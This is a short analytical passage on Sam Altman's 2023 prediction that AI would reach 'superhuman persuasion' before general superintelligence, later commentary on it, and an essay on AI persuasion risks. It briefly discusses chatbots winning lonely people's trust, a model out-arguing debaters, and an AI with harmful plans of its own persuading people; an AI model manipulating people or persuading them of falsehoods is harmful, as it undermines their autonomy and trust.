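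On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Two years later, The Decoder judged that the prediction had come to look like a sober assessment, because chatbots can affect people deeply just by being available and sounding personal. The Decoder credits Altman with predicting the strange outcomes but leaves out his claim that the persuasion would be superhuman. A chatbot can win a lonely person's trust by answering at three in the morning, when no one else is available, without being more persuasive than a human.

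By 2026 Altman's prediction looked more likely to be right, because a model had out-argued champion debaters, though mainly by writing more and faster. The prediction has come true for short typed arguments with strangers, but it is still unclear whether it holds for people who have firmly decided to refuse.

The order in which these abilities arrive may also matter less than the forecasts imply. *Risks from AI persuasion* considers whether dangerous persuasion would come before an AI with harmful plans of its own, but its author came to think the essay had worried too much about that question. People could build an AI that does what it is told and still use it to persuade one another of falsehoods.
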